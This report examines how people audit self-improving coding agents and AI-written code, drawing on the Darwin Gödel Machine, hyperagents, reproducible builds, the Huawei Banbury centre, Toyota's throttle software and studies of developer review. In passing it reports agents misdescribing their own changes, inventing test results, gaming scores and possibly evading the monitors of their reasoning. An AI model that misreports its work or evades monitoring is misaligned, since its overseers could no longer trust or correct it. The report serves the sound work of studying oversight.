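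Reading the diffs can reveal faults that don't show up in the scores. The first change recognises most test files by how their path begins. This works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level folder called `tests`, and all of the first 60 tasks came from these two projects. Astropy, another project in the benchmark, keeps its tests deeper in its folders, so the agent would treat many of them as source code and accept a solution that edited only those tests.

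### How much each change contributed

The diffs show what changed, but not how much each change helped. The direct way to find out is to remove one change and measure the loss. Zhang and colleagues removed only whole mechanisms of the search:

| Version of the system | Best SWE-bench score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 50.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% |
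| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% |

This supports keeping an archive and letting improved agents make the later changes. It doesn't show whether the better editing tool mattered more than writing three solutions.

The closest thing to a test of a single change is a comparison of two agents that both received finer-grained editing. One added options to the old edit command and scored 23.3%. The other replaced the command with an exact search-and-replace, the third change in the list, and scored 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that implementation details matter. Those details probably do matter, but the agents differed in more than their edit commands. The file codes show that the second agent started from a version that could already view selected lines, while the first did not. The scores also appear to come from different numbers of tasks, since 23.3% is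 14 out of 60 and 40.5% is 81 out of 200.

Testing the best agent on 200 tasks with each of the six changes removed in turn would cost about $7,000, at the paper's estimate of $350 per 60 tasks. The results would still be hard to interpret. A score near 50% on 200 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a change worth 3 points could easily go unnoticed. The sixth change also rewrites code that the fifth introduced, so nobody can remove the fifth alone. If an agent had added two checks for the same mistake, removing either one alone would not lower the score, and both would look useless.

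Some of the gains have no simple explanation. The best Polyglot agent was developed with OpenAI's o3-mini doing the tasks, and it gained 16.5 points over the original agent with that model, but only 1.3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The published diffs mostly make the agent run tests, study the failures and try again. Perhaps the Claude models already did this unprompted, but the paper includes no test of this. The best SWE-bench agent, by contrast, gained 30 points with the model used in its development and 40.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had not used during development.

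### Systems that also edit the way they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions that told o1 how to propose an improvement, and the agent could not change them. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the tasks and another that rewrites both parts. The underlying model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents stayed fixed.

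One hyperagent experiment comes close to removing self-made changes. The researchers took agents that had improved themselves at judging research papers and designing rewards for robots, and moved one of their two parts, both or neither to a new task, grading mathematics. The rewriting part then had 50 rounds to produce better graders, but could not change itself.

| Part carried over | Median gain in grading accuracy |
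|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points |
| The part that does tasks | 10 points |
| The part that rewrites | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The useful changes were almost all in the rewriting part. But the starting agents scored zero on grading, and the original one did so because its answers were in the wrong format. Some of the gain may just come from learning the format. The experiment also moves all of a part's accumulated edits at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any single edit. The researchers credit two features in particular, a tracker that compares scores across versions and a memory for notes. They picked these out by reading the code and did not test how much performance would drop without either one.

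*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports a finding from the Huxley-Gödel Machine that an agent's current score doesn't always match its potential for further improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by how well all its descendants do (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). An overseer who approves a change because of its current score may not see its main effect until several versions later.

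Some systems improve themselves without rewriting the agent that does the work. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Dream-RSI improves only the policy for exploring and leaves the coding agent unchanged. Comparing versions of the coding agent would therefore show no difference, even though the system had changed how it searches for solutions.

### What each system leaves for an auditor

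*SelfSearch* (2026) describes an agent that improves itself without task scores. Each round produces a successor and a record of how the agent made it, and the successor reads that record before making the next change.

| System | Changes and logs | Stated reasons | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Diffs, ancestry, full logs | A proposal by another model before each change | For every agent tested |
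| Hyperagents | Diffs, failures, full logs | Notes the agent chooses to keep | For every agent tested |
| SelfSearch | Successive versions and a record of each round | Whatever the record contains | None during the search |

The hyperagent's extra freedom makes it harder to audit. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a written purpose for every change because people built that step into it, whereas a hyperagent starts with the instruction to modify any part of its code and has no built-in step that makes it record its reasons. It may also edit its own memory and logging. The auditor should therefore rely on logs kept by the fixed program around the hyperagent.

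In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a logged score once rose without the intended improvement, which the researchers could see because they had recorded the change. *SelfSearch* has no score that could be misread in this way or that could show when a change has made the agent worse. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) keeps the scaffold in a source-code repository so that people can inspect each change before testing it, but acknowledges that inspection doesn't establish how capable the agent is.

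Systems that change while they run are harder to audit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two. Gödel Agent uses monkey patching, which replaces parts of a running program in the computer's memory. The source file can stay the same, so an ordinary diff would not show the change. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools during a task. An auditor would need a copy of the tools saved from each task, because earlier versions may no longer exist.

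### Whether an agent's own account can serve as documentation

An agent can describe its change in plain English, and this description is often the only part of the record a lay overseer can read. No large study seems to have measured how often such descriptions are accurate, but the published records contain some useful cases.

The fourth change in the highest-scoring SWE-bench agent includes a false comment. In it, the agent wrote that its new code summarises the conversation but "keeps tool results as is for accuracy". In fact, the code keeps only the last two messages and replaces everything earlier, including any tool results, with a summary. The comment on the sixth change is accurate. The false comment survived because the benchmark tests how code behaves and doesn't check whether its comments are true.

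Zhang and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes invented test results when its input was very long. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. The agent's message alone would have convinced most readers, but the log contained no matching command. People can introduce errors too. The paper appears to have swapped the proposals for the two agents with finer-grained editing, because the proposal that asks for search-and-replace is printed with the diff that adds options to the old command. Storing each proposal in the same file as its diff would make such mix-ups less likely.

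More systematic evidence comes from outside programming. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. These models are old, and explaining a code change is a different task, but the result shows that a model's explanation can sound complete and still omit what determined its answer.

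Newer models may reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) warns that models like Astra could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning. This warning is based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the overview describes the model's reasoning as substantially harder for people to monitor than GPT-5.6's. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry less about Astra than about later models built on a similar design, whose reasoning people might not be able to read at all. Diffs and test results don't have this weakness, because their accuracy doesn't depend on what the model writes.

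An agent's account is still useful because its claims can be checked. One hyperagent noted that its accuracy at judging papers had fallen from 61% to 52% and that it was now accepting 94% of them. An auditor can compare both figures with the scoring program's log. The agent blamed an earlier change for overcorrecting, which is a guess until someone undoes that change and measures again. It also set a target of 62% to 64% for the next version, and the next evaluation would show whether it had met that target. Checking these notes is especially important because later versions read them and act on them.

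The owner of the spending agent could require the same kind of detail. If the agent reports only that it "improved the limiter", the owner has nothing to test and can send the change back. If it reports that the new limiter refuses the same purchases as the old one, the owner can disprove that with one purchase of 10 at a total of 95.

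## Outside audits of systems built by others

Zhang and colleagues could rely on their logs because they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on their own computers. But outside auditors usually get the source code from the company they are auditing, so they first have to find out whether customers are running that code.

### Building the same program twice

The obvious test is to compile the source code again and compare the result with the binary that customers have. With most software this fails even when everybody is honest. Someone who compiles the spending limiter on Monday and again on Tuesday may get two different binaries from the same text, for reasons like these:

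| What varies | How it changes the binary | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | A tool writes the build date into the file | Use a fixed date, such as that of the last edit |
| Location | Debugging information records the folder's full name | Remove the name or replace it with a standard one |
| Order of files | A tool joins the pieces in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort them first |
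| Tool versions | A newer compiler chooses different instructions | Record the exact versions and install those |
| Randomness | A tool makes up random internal names | Fix the starting number of the random sequence |

Once the developers have removed these differences, they have a repeatable build (most programmers call it a reproducible build). An independent check then takes four steps:

1. The developers publish the source code, a list of the exact tools and settings, and the binary.
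2. Somebody else sets up a clean machine with those tools and compiles the source.
3. Both sides calculate a fingerprint of their binary, a short code that in practice changes completely if even one bit of the file changes.
4. If the fingerprints match, the binary came from that source, unless something corrupted both builds in the same way. If they differ, a comparison tool unpacks the two files and lists the differences.

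A lay overseer can do the comparison in step 3 by eye, but someone with more training has to explain a mismatch, because a stray date and a deliberate alteration both change the fingerprint.

Some auditors settle for binary equivalence, which permits differences between the binaries if the auditors can explain why they are harmless. This is easier to achieve than an exact match, but each explanation requires an expert's judgement, and a lay overseer can no longer just compare two codes.

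Rebuilding catches attacks like the one on the American software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020. The attackers put a program on the company's build server that replaced one source file during compilation. The stored source code stayed clean, but as many as 18,000 customers installed the altered binary. Anyone who had compiled the clean source elsewhere would have got a different binary from the one SolarWinds distributed.

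Rebuilding would not have caught the back door that Andres Freund found in the compression tool xz in 2024. The attacker had become one of the project's maintainers and hid the back door in the official release files. An auditor who built from those files would have reproduced the back door.

Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, has worked on repeatable builds for more than a decade. Debian 13, released in August 2025, contains 69,830 packages, and around that time testers could reproduce roughly 95% of Debian's packages exactly. At that rate, about 3,500 packages still fail. Debian depends largely on volunteers and uses code from thousands of separate projects, so a company that controls all of its own code has less excuse for such failures.

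### Checking a compiler with another compiler

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, the co-creator of Unix, showed that reading a program's source code isn't enough to establish that its compiler can be trusted. A rigged compiler can add a back door to other programs and to new copies of itself even when all the source code is clean. If both parties to a repeatable build use the same rigged compiler, the fingerprints of their binaries will match even though both binaries contain the back door.

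David A. Wheeler's remedy, which he calls diverse double-compiling, needs a second compiler from an unrelated source. Suppose an auditor suspects a compiler, and its makers say that they produced it by having it compile its own published source code. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. The result is a new compiler. Its instructions differ from the suspect's, because a different tool chose them, but it should behave as the source code describes.
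2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result of step 2 with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler's binary is faithful to its source, the binaries will match exactly, because in both cases a compiler that behaves as the source describes has compiled that source. A back door that exists only in the suspect compiler's binary will show up as a difference. The unrelated compiler can be slow, and it can even have a back door, as long as that doesn't affect the suspect compiler. The method also needs compilers that always give the same output for the same input.

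Wheeler tried this method on real compilers, and it exposed a back door planted in one of them. In an early test on a small compiler called tcc, he got a mismatch that had nothing to do with an attack. One cause was that tcc left two unused bytes filled with whatever was already in memory.

The remedy depends on the two compilers being independent, as with AI reviewers. If an AI rewrites its own compiler, a second compiler written by the same AI is a poor choice for this test. An old compiler written by people would be much better, because they could not have planned for the AI's version.

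### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The longest public record of an outside audit like this covers equipment that the Chinese company Huawei supplied to British telephone networks. In November 2010 Huawei and the UK government opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for security risks in the equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Verdict quotes Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible, as saying that Huawei owned the centre to protect its intellectual property.

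In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that this amounted to Huawei "effectively policing themselves", according to the Taipei Times (2016). The government responded in 2014 by setting up an oversight board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reports that the centre had 38 staff in 2018, including people who had accepted a job offer. They completed 39 product evaluations that year, up from 27 in 2017, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the network operators. Many were basic, such as default passwords and faults that would let a stranger crash the equipment. The NCSC rated the staff as world-class. Yet after eight years of this work, the board could not be confident that the binaries in British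 networks were built from the source code in Banbury.

The centre had first tried to match the two in 2011, but failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to send the full code, and it appears to have done so since 2017. So the inspectors were probably reading incomplete source code for about the first six years.

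By 2018 Huawei had picked four products for a trial of binary equivalence. The centre had confirmed a repeatable build for only one of them, a piece of broadband equipment. No operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that British networks didn't have.

### Why the builds did not match

The board asked the centre to find out what was going wrong, and it traced the trouble to the way Huawei built its software.

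Huawei compiled its products on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a company can create afresh for every build. Many of Huawei's still held source code and other files from earlier builds. A compiler might use one of these old files, and the published source would then no longer match the binary.

The tools were also unpredictable. Some were long out of support, some gave different output each time, and some optimised a program differently depending on the settings of the machine they ran on.

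Version labels were unreliable too. The centre found components that had the same version number but differed significantly. If two copies of the spending limiter were both labelled 2.1, but only one added the cost of the next purchase, an overseer's approval of "version 2.1" could apply to either. Some components also went back to an older version when the product around them moved to a newer one.

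Together these faults gave the NCSC "limited confidence" in Huawei's own ability to understand what any given build contained. Huawei, like the inspectors, may not have known what was in its product, in which case it could not have told them even if it was fully honest. The centre had described many of the same problems in 2016, and Huawei rejected its findings.

One example is OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting traffic, which needs prompt updates because attackers study it closely. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, the centre found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL in four different versions, plus 304 partial copies. The next version had only 6 complete copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

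The same software contained a trap for anyone reading the source. Copying data in memory is dangerous if the program doesn't check that the data will fit, so Huawei's rules required safe functions that take the available space into account. The centre found lines that worked roughly like this:

```
#define SAFE_copy(to, space, from, amount)  copy(to, from, amount)
```

This makes the compiler replace every safe copy with an unsafe one and ignore the available space. Someone reading the rest of the program would see only calls to `SAFE_copy`. The board said that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice". The centre counted function calls in the binary itself to find out what the equipment did. On one board that handles untrusted communications, about 11% of the direct calls to copy functions went to unsafe versions.

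The board stressed that proving which source code a binary came from does not show whether the code is good or secure. If Huawei had achieved perfect binary equivalence in 2018, the inspectors could have been certain that all those copies of OpenSSL were running in British networks, but not that the copies were secure.

The NCSC also believed that the defects resulted from poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state, and pointed out that many different attackers could exploit them. The board, including Huawei's representatives, agreed the report unanimously. The published reasons for clearing the state are brief, and a disorderly build process would make a deliberate alteration harder to find. But the published evidence looks much more like carelessness than sabotage, because a saboteur needs only one good vulnerability and has no use for 70 copies of a library.

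### Eight builds and no overall improvement

Things had improved a little a year later. In its report on 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board said that the centre had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds. For those products, the inspectors now knew that the source code they had examined matched the software running on the networks. But Huawei had done the work as a special project for the UK, and the NCSC doubted that the improvement would last unless Huawei's normal process produced matching builds.

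Knowing what was running also didn't reduce how much the centre had to inspect. Four British operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the versions differed so much that the centre had to analyse each one. It had no evidence that other countries used the same versions, so it couldn't benefit from inspections done elsewhere.

In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in some broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them on time, but the fix added a command that switched off a whole layer of the product's defences.

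The centre reported significantly more vulnerabilities in 2019 than in 2018. The NCSC thought this was because the inspectors had become better at finding faults and had looked at some especially badly written components. It did not conclude that the products had got worse. An overseer who sees only the totals can't tell these explanations apart, which is another reason to seed known faults.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* again gives a figure of eight product builds for 2020, without specifying whether they were the same eight. Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year, but the board still found "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected.

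The board was half right when it argued in earlier years that finding so many faults showed the arrangement was working properly. Operators could protect their networks better because they knew where the weak points were, and the NCSC said that it could give even limited assurance only because of this knowledge. But the inspectors could not make Huawei write better software, and refusing the equipment would have meant replacing it, because it was already in the networks.

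In the end, politics affected Huawei's place in UK networks more than the audits did. American sanctions forced Huawei to redesign products with different components, and the NCSC worried that the centre could no longer give enough assurance about some of the redesigned products. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* announced the ban in July 2020. The ban did not cover all equipment, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Consults on Plans to Restrict Huawei’s Involvement in Telecoms Networks* describes a later proposal that would let Huawei keep up to 35% of the equipment in full-fibre broadband networks.

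The sanctions also covered the centre, because it was part of Huawei, and delayed its purchases of testing tools. In November 2020 the centre therefore moved to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still indirectly owned.

The public record then stops. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, says that the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, shelved the annual report, although work in Banbury continued. In June 2024 TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the government had ended the oversight board in favour of "stronger departmental governance arrangements". The centre's company still legally exists. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a copy of entries in the company register, lists accounts for 2024 and a routine filing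 from December 2025, but these don't show how much inspecting it does.

A 2021 law sets security duties for all British telecoms providers, whoever makes their equipment. techUK's *Telecoms security and resilience* reports that in June 2026 the government prepared the first update to the law's code of practice, and that many of the new measures are not due until December 2029.

### Two audits of Toyota's throttle

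Two groups of experts examined largely the same Toyota software and came to different conclusions. After many American drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, the national road safety regulator asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause, and NASA published its findings in 2011. Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, later studied the code for people suing Toyota, and testified in an Oklahoma court in October 2013 about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry.

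| | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | The regulator | The plaintiffs' lawyers |
| Question | Can the electronics explain the reported cases? | Is the software defective, and did it probably cause this crash? |
| Time | About 10 months | About 18 months |
| Code | More than 280,000 lines for the main processor | The main processor and a second chip that monitors it |
| Methods | Automatic code analysis, mathematical models, tests on cars | Close reading in a guarded room, automatic analysis, tests with deliberately corrupted memory |
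| Conclusion | No electronic cause found, but none ruled out | Defects that could hold the throttle open and probably did |

Barr argued that a single flipped bit in one small table in the computer's memory could leave the throttle open after the driver released the pedal. The throttle software consisted of several tasks that took turns to run, and the table recorded which ones were active. If electrical noise or a software fault flipped a bit in the table, one task could stop without warning. That task calculated how far to open the throttle and performed many of the safety checks.

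A watchdog is a timer that restarts a computer when its software stalls. According to Barr, Toyota's watchdog did not restart the computer when this one task stopped. The monitoring chip might intervene when the driver pressed the brake, but a driver who was already braking might first have to release the pedal, which few people would do in a runaway car.

NASA had also considered corrupted memory, but it believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, which would have made this failure very unlikely. Barr testified that the 2005 Camry had no such protection and that NASA had not seen the monitoring chip's code. Any engineer with the right access could have settled the disagreement about memory protection by checking the hardware, without more sophisticated methods.

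NASA and Barr also needed different amounts of proof. NASA was looking for evidence that the electronics had caused real incidents. It also wrote that no reasonable amount of analysis could prove such a complex system free of errors, so failing to find a cause did not clear the electronics. Many news reports left out this caveat. Barr had to persuade a jury that the software was more likely than not to blame. He couldn't show that a bit had flipped in that car, because this kind of failure leaves no trace once the engine is off. Toyota objected that nobody had ever seen the failure he described happen on the road.

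Some simple arithmetic shows why neither testing nor Toyota's objection could settle the matter. Suppose the fault occurs once in every 10 million hours of driving. A test fleet of 10 cars that runs day and night for 10 months covers about 73,000 hours and has a 0.7% chance of seeing it. If 5 million customers each drive 400 hours a year, they cover 2 billion hours, and the fault occurs about 200 times a year. (These figures are made up, since nobody knows the real rate.)

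The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could add punitive damages. A verdict isn't an engineering result, and Barr worked for one side. The regulator thought drivers pressing the wrong pedal probably caused most of the reported cases. That is compatible with much of Barr's analysis, because software can have a dangerous fault that explains few or none of the complaints about it. Barr gives good reason to think the code was badly designed, but weaker reason to think it caused that crash.

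### Auditing a system that keeps changing

An overseer of a self-modifying AI would face several of the same problems. In both cases, the company being inspected largely decided what the inspectors could see, and what they could not see mattered more than their skill. The agent's owner should therefore ask an auditor what the audit did not cover as well as what it found. An audit that covers the limiter's source code but not the service that supplies its prices has a gap much like the unseen monitoring chip.

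The Banbury centre also shows how people who can't read code can oversee the people who inspect it. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. They looked at who controlled the budget and hiring, who chose the products for inspection, and whether equipment arrived on time, but they did not judge the centre's technical work. For 2020 they noted that six of nine hardware requests had arrived late and that a letter giving the centre's director authority over money and staff had lapsed for a time. Lay overseers could ask the same questions about the outside evaluators whom some AI companies now plan to host. But the accountants' clean reports are weak evidence about the software. They found no major concerns in 2018, when the board couldn't be sure that the inspectors had the right source code.

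Unlike the overseers this report considers, all of these auditors were experts. The inspectors in Banbury wrote their own analysis tools, and Barr had spent his career working on this kind of software. They still struggled, which suggests that a non-expert working alone would struggle more.

The products also changed slowly. The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years, and with 38 staff and 39 evaluations, each took roughly one person-year. Barr was studying code for a car that had been on sale for about eight years. NASA's engineers reviewed the 280,000 lines at about 900 a day, even with heavy use of automatic tools. Claude translated Bun at about 49,000 lines a day. An AI that rewrites itself every week would make either audit out of date long before it was finished.

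This is much less of a problem for rebuilding, which a computer can do after every change without understanding any of them. An AI could also do the tedious work of making its own builds repeatable. Unlike the British government, the agent's owner doesn't have to install a change before investigating it. The owner can refuse any new version that two independent parties fail to rebuild, and can demand a formal proof about the few lines of code that matter most, such as the limiter.

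This works for the scaffold but not for the model. Fingerprints can confirm that the weights now running are the ones an auditor tested, which is useful and takes little computation. To confirm where the weights came from, someone would have to repeat the training at enormous cost, and rounding could still make the new weights differ. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a partial substitute. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training, and a verifier repeats the training for some of those intervals and checks that the results are close enough to the saved copies. Somebody would have to decide how close is enough, and the developer would have to let the verifier use the training data.

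## How AI-written code is overseen in practice

Outside auditors never review most AI-written code. The people who asked for it decide whether to use it, and some of them can't read it. Ferris and Bonilla studied one such person, the woman with no formal software training who had AI agents build her a healthcare platform, which helps a working practice with its notes, scheduling and payroll. They interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

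### What the healthcare operator kept for herself

A change reached the live platform in five steps:

1. The operator described what she wanted, and approved or revised the agent's plan before it wrote any code.
2. The agent wrote the code, which had to pass the project's tests.
3. A second agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation with her, reviewed the code.
4. The change went onto a private copy of the platform, where she tried it out.
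5. She decided whether it should go live.

She left the writing and most of the technical review to agents, but kept the decisions with lasting effects, including what the agents remembered. Every session started afresh, so the agent first read a rulebook with lessons from earlier work. Agents could propose new lessons, but she had to approve them. File permissions and the design of the system kept the agents from accessing the practice's real data, so this protection didn't depend on the agents following instructions.

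For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question without showing them each other's answers. The everyday reviewers were less independent because they were Claude models, like the agent that wrote the code.

She checked her tests by recreating failures. For example, she could damage a test backup to see whether the backup check detected it. When she confirmed a fault, she had an agent fix it, look for similar faults elsewhere, and sometimes add a permanent test.

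Ferris and Bonilla compared these checks with four outside sources that nobody had consulted while building them, including well-known lists of security weaknesses and the American rules on health data, to see what the checks had missed. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. This is impressive for someone who can't read the code, but an attacker may need only one of the other 15. The lists are also public, so the models may have learned them in training. A check can also cover an item without working properly, as several of hers did.

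| What went wrong | What to ask about any check | What this could mean for the spending limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Backup monitors confirmed that steps had happened, not that a usable backup existed | Does it look at the outcome itself? | Compare the limit with the bank statement, not with the agent's own total |
| An audit stopped running and nothing raised an alarm | Is there evidence that it ran? | Expect a dated report every day, even if there were no purchases |
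| A report left missing checks out of its pass rate | Do missing results show up? | If 80 of 100 checks pass and 20 never run, report 80%, not 100% |
| A monitor mistook slow work for a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform | What can it do if it is wrong? | Let it pause purchases, but not rewrite the limiter |

An overseer can ask all four questions without reading code. The clearest failures were in things the operator couldn't see herself. She could try a new scheduling page on the private copy, but she relied on other software to check whether a backup was usable.

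This is one retrospective case, and the operator helped create both the platform and the process for overseeing it. Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that her methods reduced the number of faults or made the platform secure. The records also contain only failures that somebody noticed.

### Human review as the volume grows

Professional programmers can read the code, but they have much more of it to review. Bodkin and colleagues measured how review has changed in public projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they detected no AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026. Each quarter had 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests.

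People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of the number of changes they accept, so a few busy projects may explain it. Only 17% of pull requests showed signs of AI use by the end, but many tools leave no trace, so some of the changes counted as non-AI were probably AI-written too.

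The human review rate was far lower for 42 "fleet" accounts, which use automation to submit large numbers of changes. Each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. Their review rate fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% at its lowest point in 2026, though only to about 40% in projects that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues picked these accounts by volume alone, so the figures don't measure how much of their code AI wrote. But the accounts' share of accepted changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, so whether people review their code matters more than it did.

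Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024 they wrote about four per thousand lines. By June 2026 they wrote about 1.4 per thousand lines for changes with signs of AI (36% of the early 2024 rate) and about 1.8 for the rest (46%).

A typical regular contributor was also submitting 2.83 times as much code, so reviewers had not necessarily stopped paying attention. Multiplying 2.83 by 0.36 or 0.46 gives 1.0 or 1.3, so they may have written as many comments as before, or more. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of changes. The same amount of human attention now has to cover much more code.

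Comments are a weak measure of understanding for other reasons too. The line counts include files generated by tools, which few people would comment on. A reviewer can study a change for an hour and approve it without commenting, or object to a variable's name without knowing what the code does. Bodkin and colleagues accept that such figures can't show whether anyone understood a change, and would use them only to help choose which teams to examine.

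*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks the same developers over time at a mid-sized software company, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in accepted pull requests.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
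| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Total volume grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

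Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and after an AI-written change its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than to start a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results would also fit if AI reviewers had made up for the missing human ones, or if human review had never caught many serious bugs. These measures also miss any fault nobody has noticed yet. The faulty limiter, for example, would look like a success until the agent overspent and somebody checked.

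### What developers do instead of reading everything

Interviews give some idea of what may lie behind a silent approval. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers put a lot of effort into planning with the agent and dividing the work into small tasks, but they rarely watched it work. When they reviewed the result, they used four shortcuts:

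- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and reviewed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". An expert can evidently become a lay overseer by working in an unfamiliar language. Another developer was more confident when two different agents gave similar answers, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

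Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can fully check. This seems fair for relying on tests, provided somebody has made sure the tests are good. Relying on the plan is riskier, because the agent writes it before doing the work. The developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One approved every line in software that colleagues depended on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

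Developers know that these habits have drawbacks. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 programmers who use agents and found that 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Yet 11 wanted the agent to consult them only at important milestones.

Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to consult its user. In a small test, a simulated cautious user wanted to be consulted about four of eleven edits. Claude Code was given this preference as written instructions and asked about two of the four. Hedwig, which uses a program outside the model to decide when to ask, asked about all four and two others. This result supports enforcing such rules outside the model, as the healthcare operator did with data access. But Hedwig also asks less often about the kinds of edit its user usually approves, so a user who approves everything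 without looking would teach it to stop asking.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that approving an agent's work properly requires judging each decision as an expert would, anticipating side effects, and keeping track of the agent's goals, plan and past actions. They argue that current interfaces aren't designed to support this.

### Examining the people instead of the code

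Some researchers at leading AI companies have stopped reading much of the AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits are meant to show whether anyone still understands the work.

An audit covers one "contribution", such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. It may consist of many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result has to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did. The auditors study the contribution before they tell the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. How much they need to know depends on the subject:

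| Subject | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Design, how the software behaves, how and why the team made its choices | Deep |
| Main findings and analysis of the results | Good familiarity |
| What happens inside the model and why it behaves as it does | No more than is usual in the industry |

At least one person must have an adequate answer to each important question, though it need not be the same person for every question. The auditors grade the team on what it understood when it approved the work, not on what it learned afterwards.

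Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example, which Claude drafted and they edited. A team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them on accuracy and safety, and passes the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program excludes any training run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program instead fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs. If those runs scored 60, 80 and 90 for safety, a run that crashed before its safety test would get 80. Nobody on the team knows whether the program has ever chosen such a run. The team fails the audit, although somebody had reviewed every pull request and all the tests had passed.

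In a second example, an engineer can't explain an odd result and gives a poor reason for ignoring it. The team still passes because the engineer knows what was done and what remains unexplained. A pass therefore shows that somebody understands the work, but the work may still be poor.

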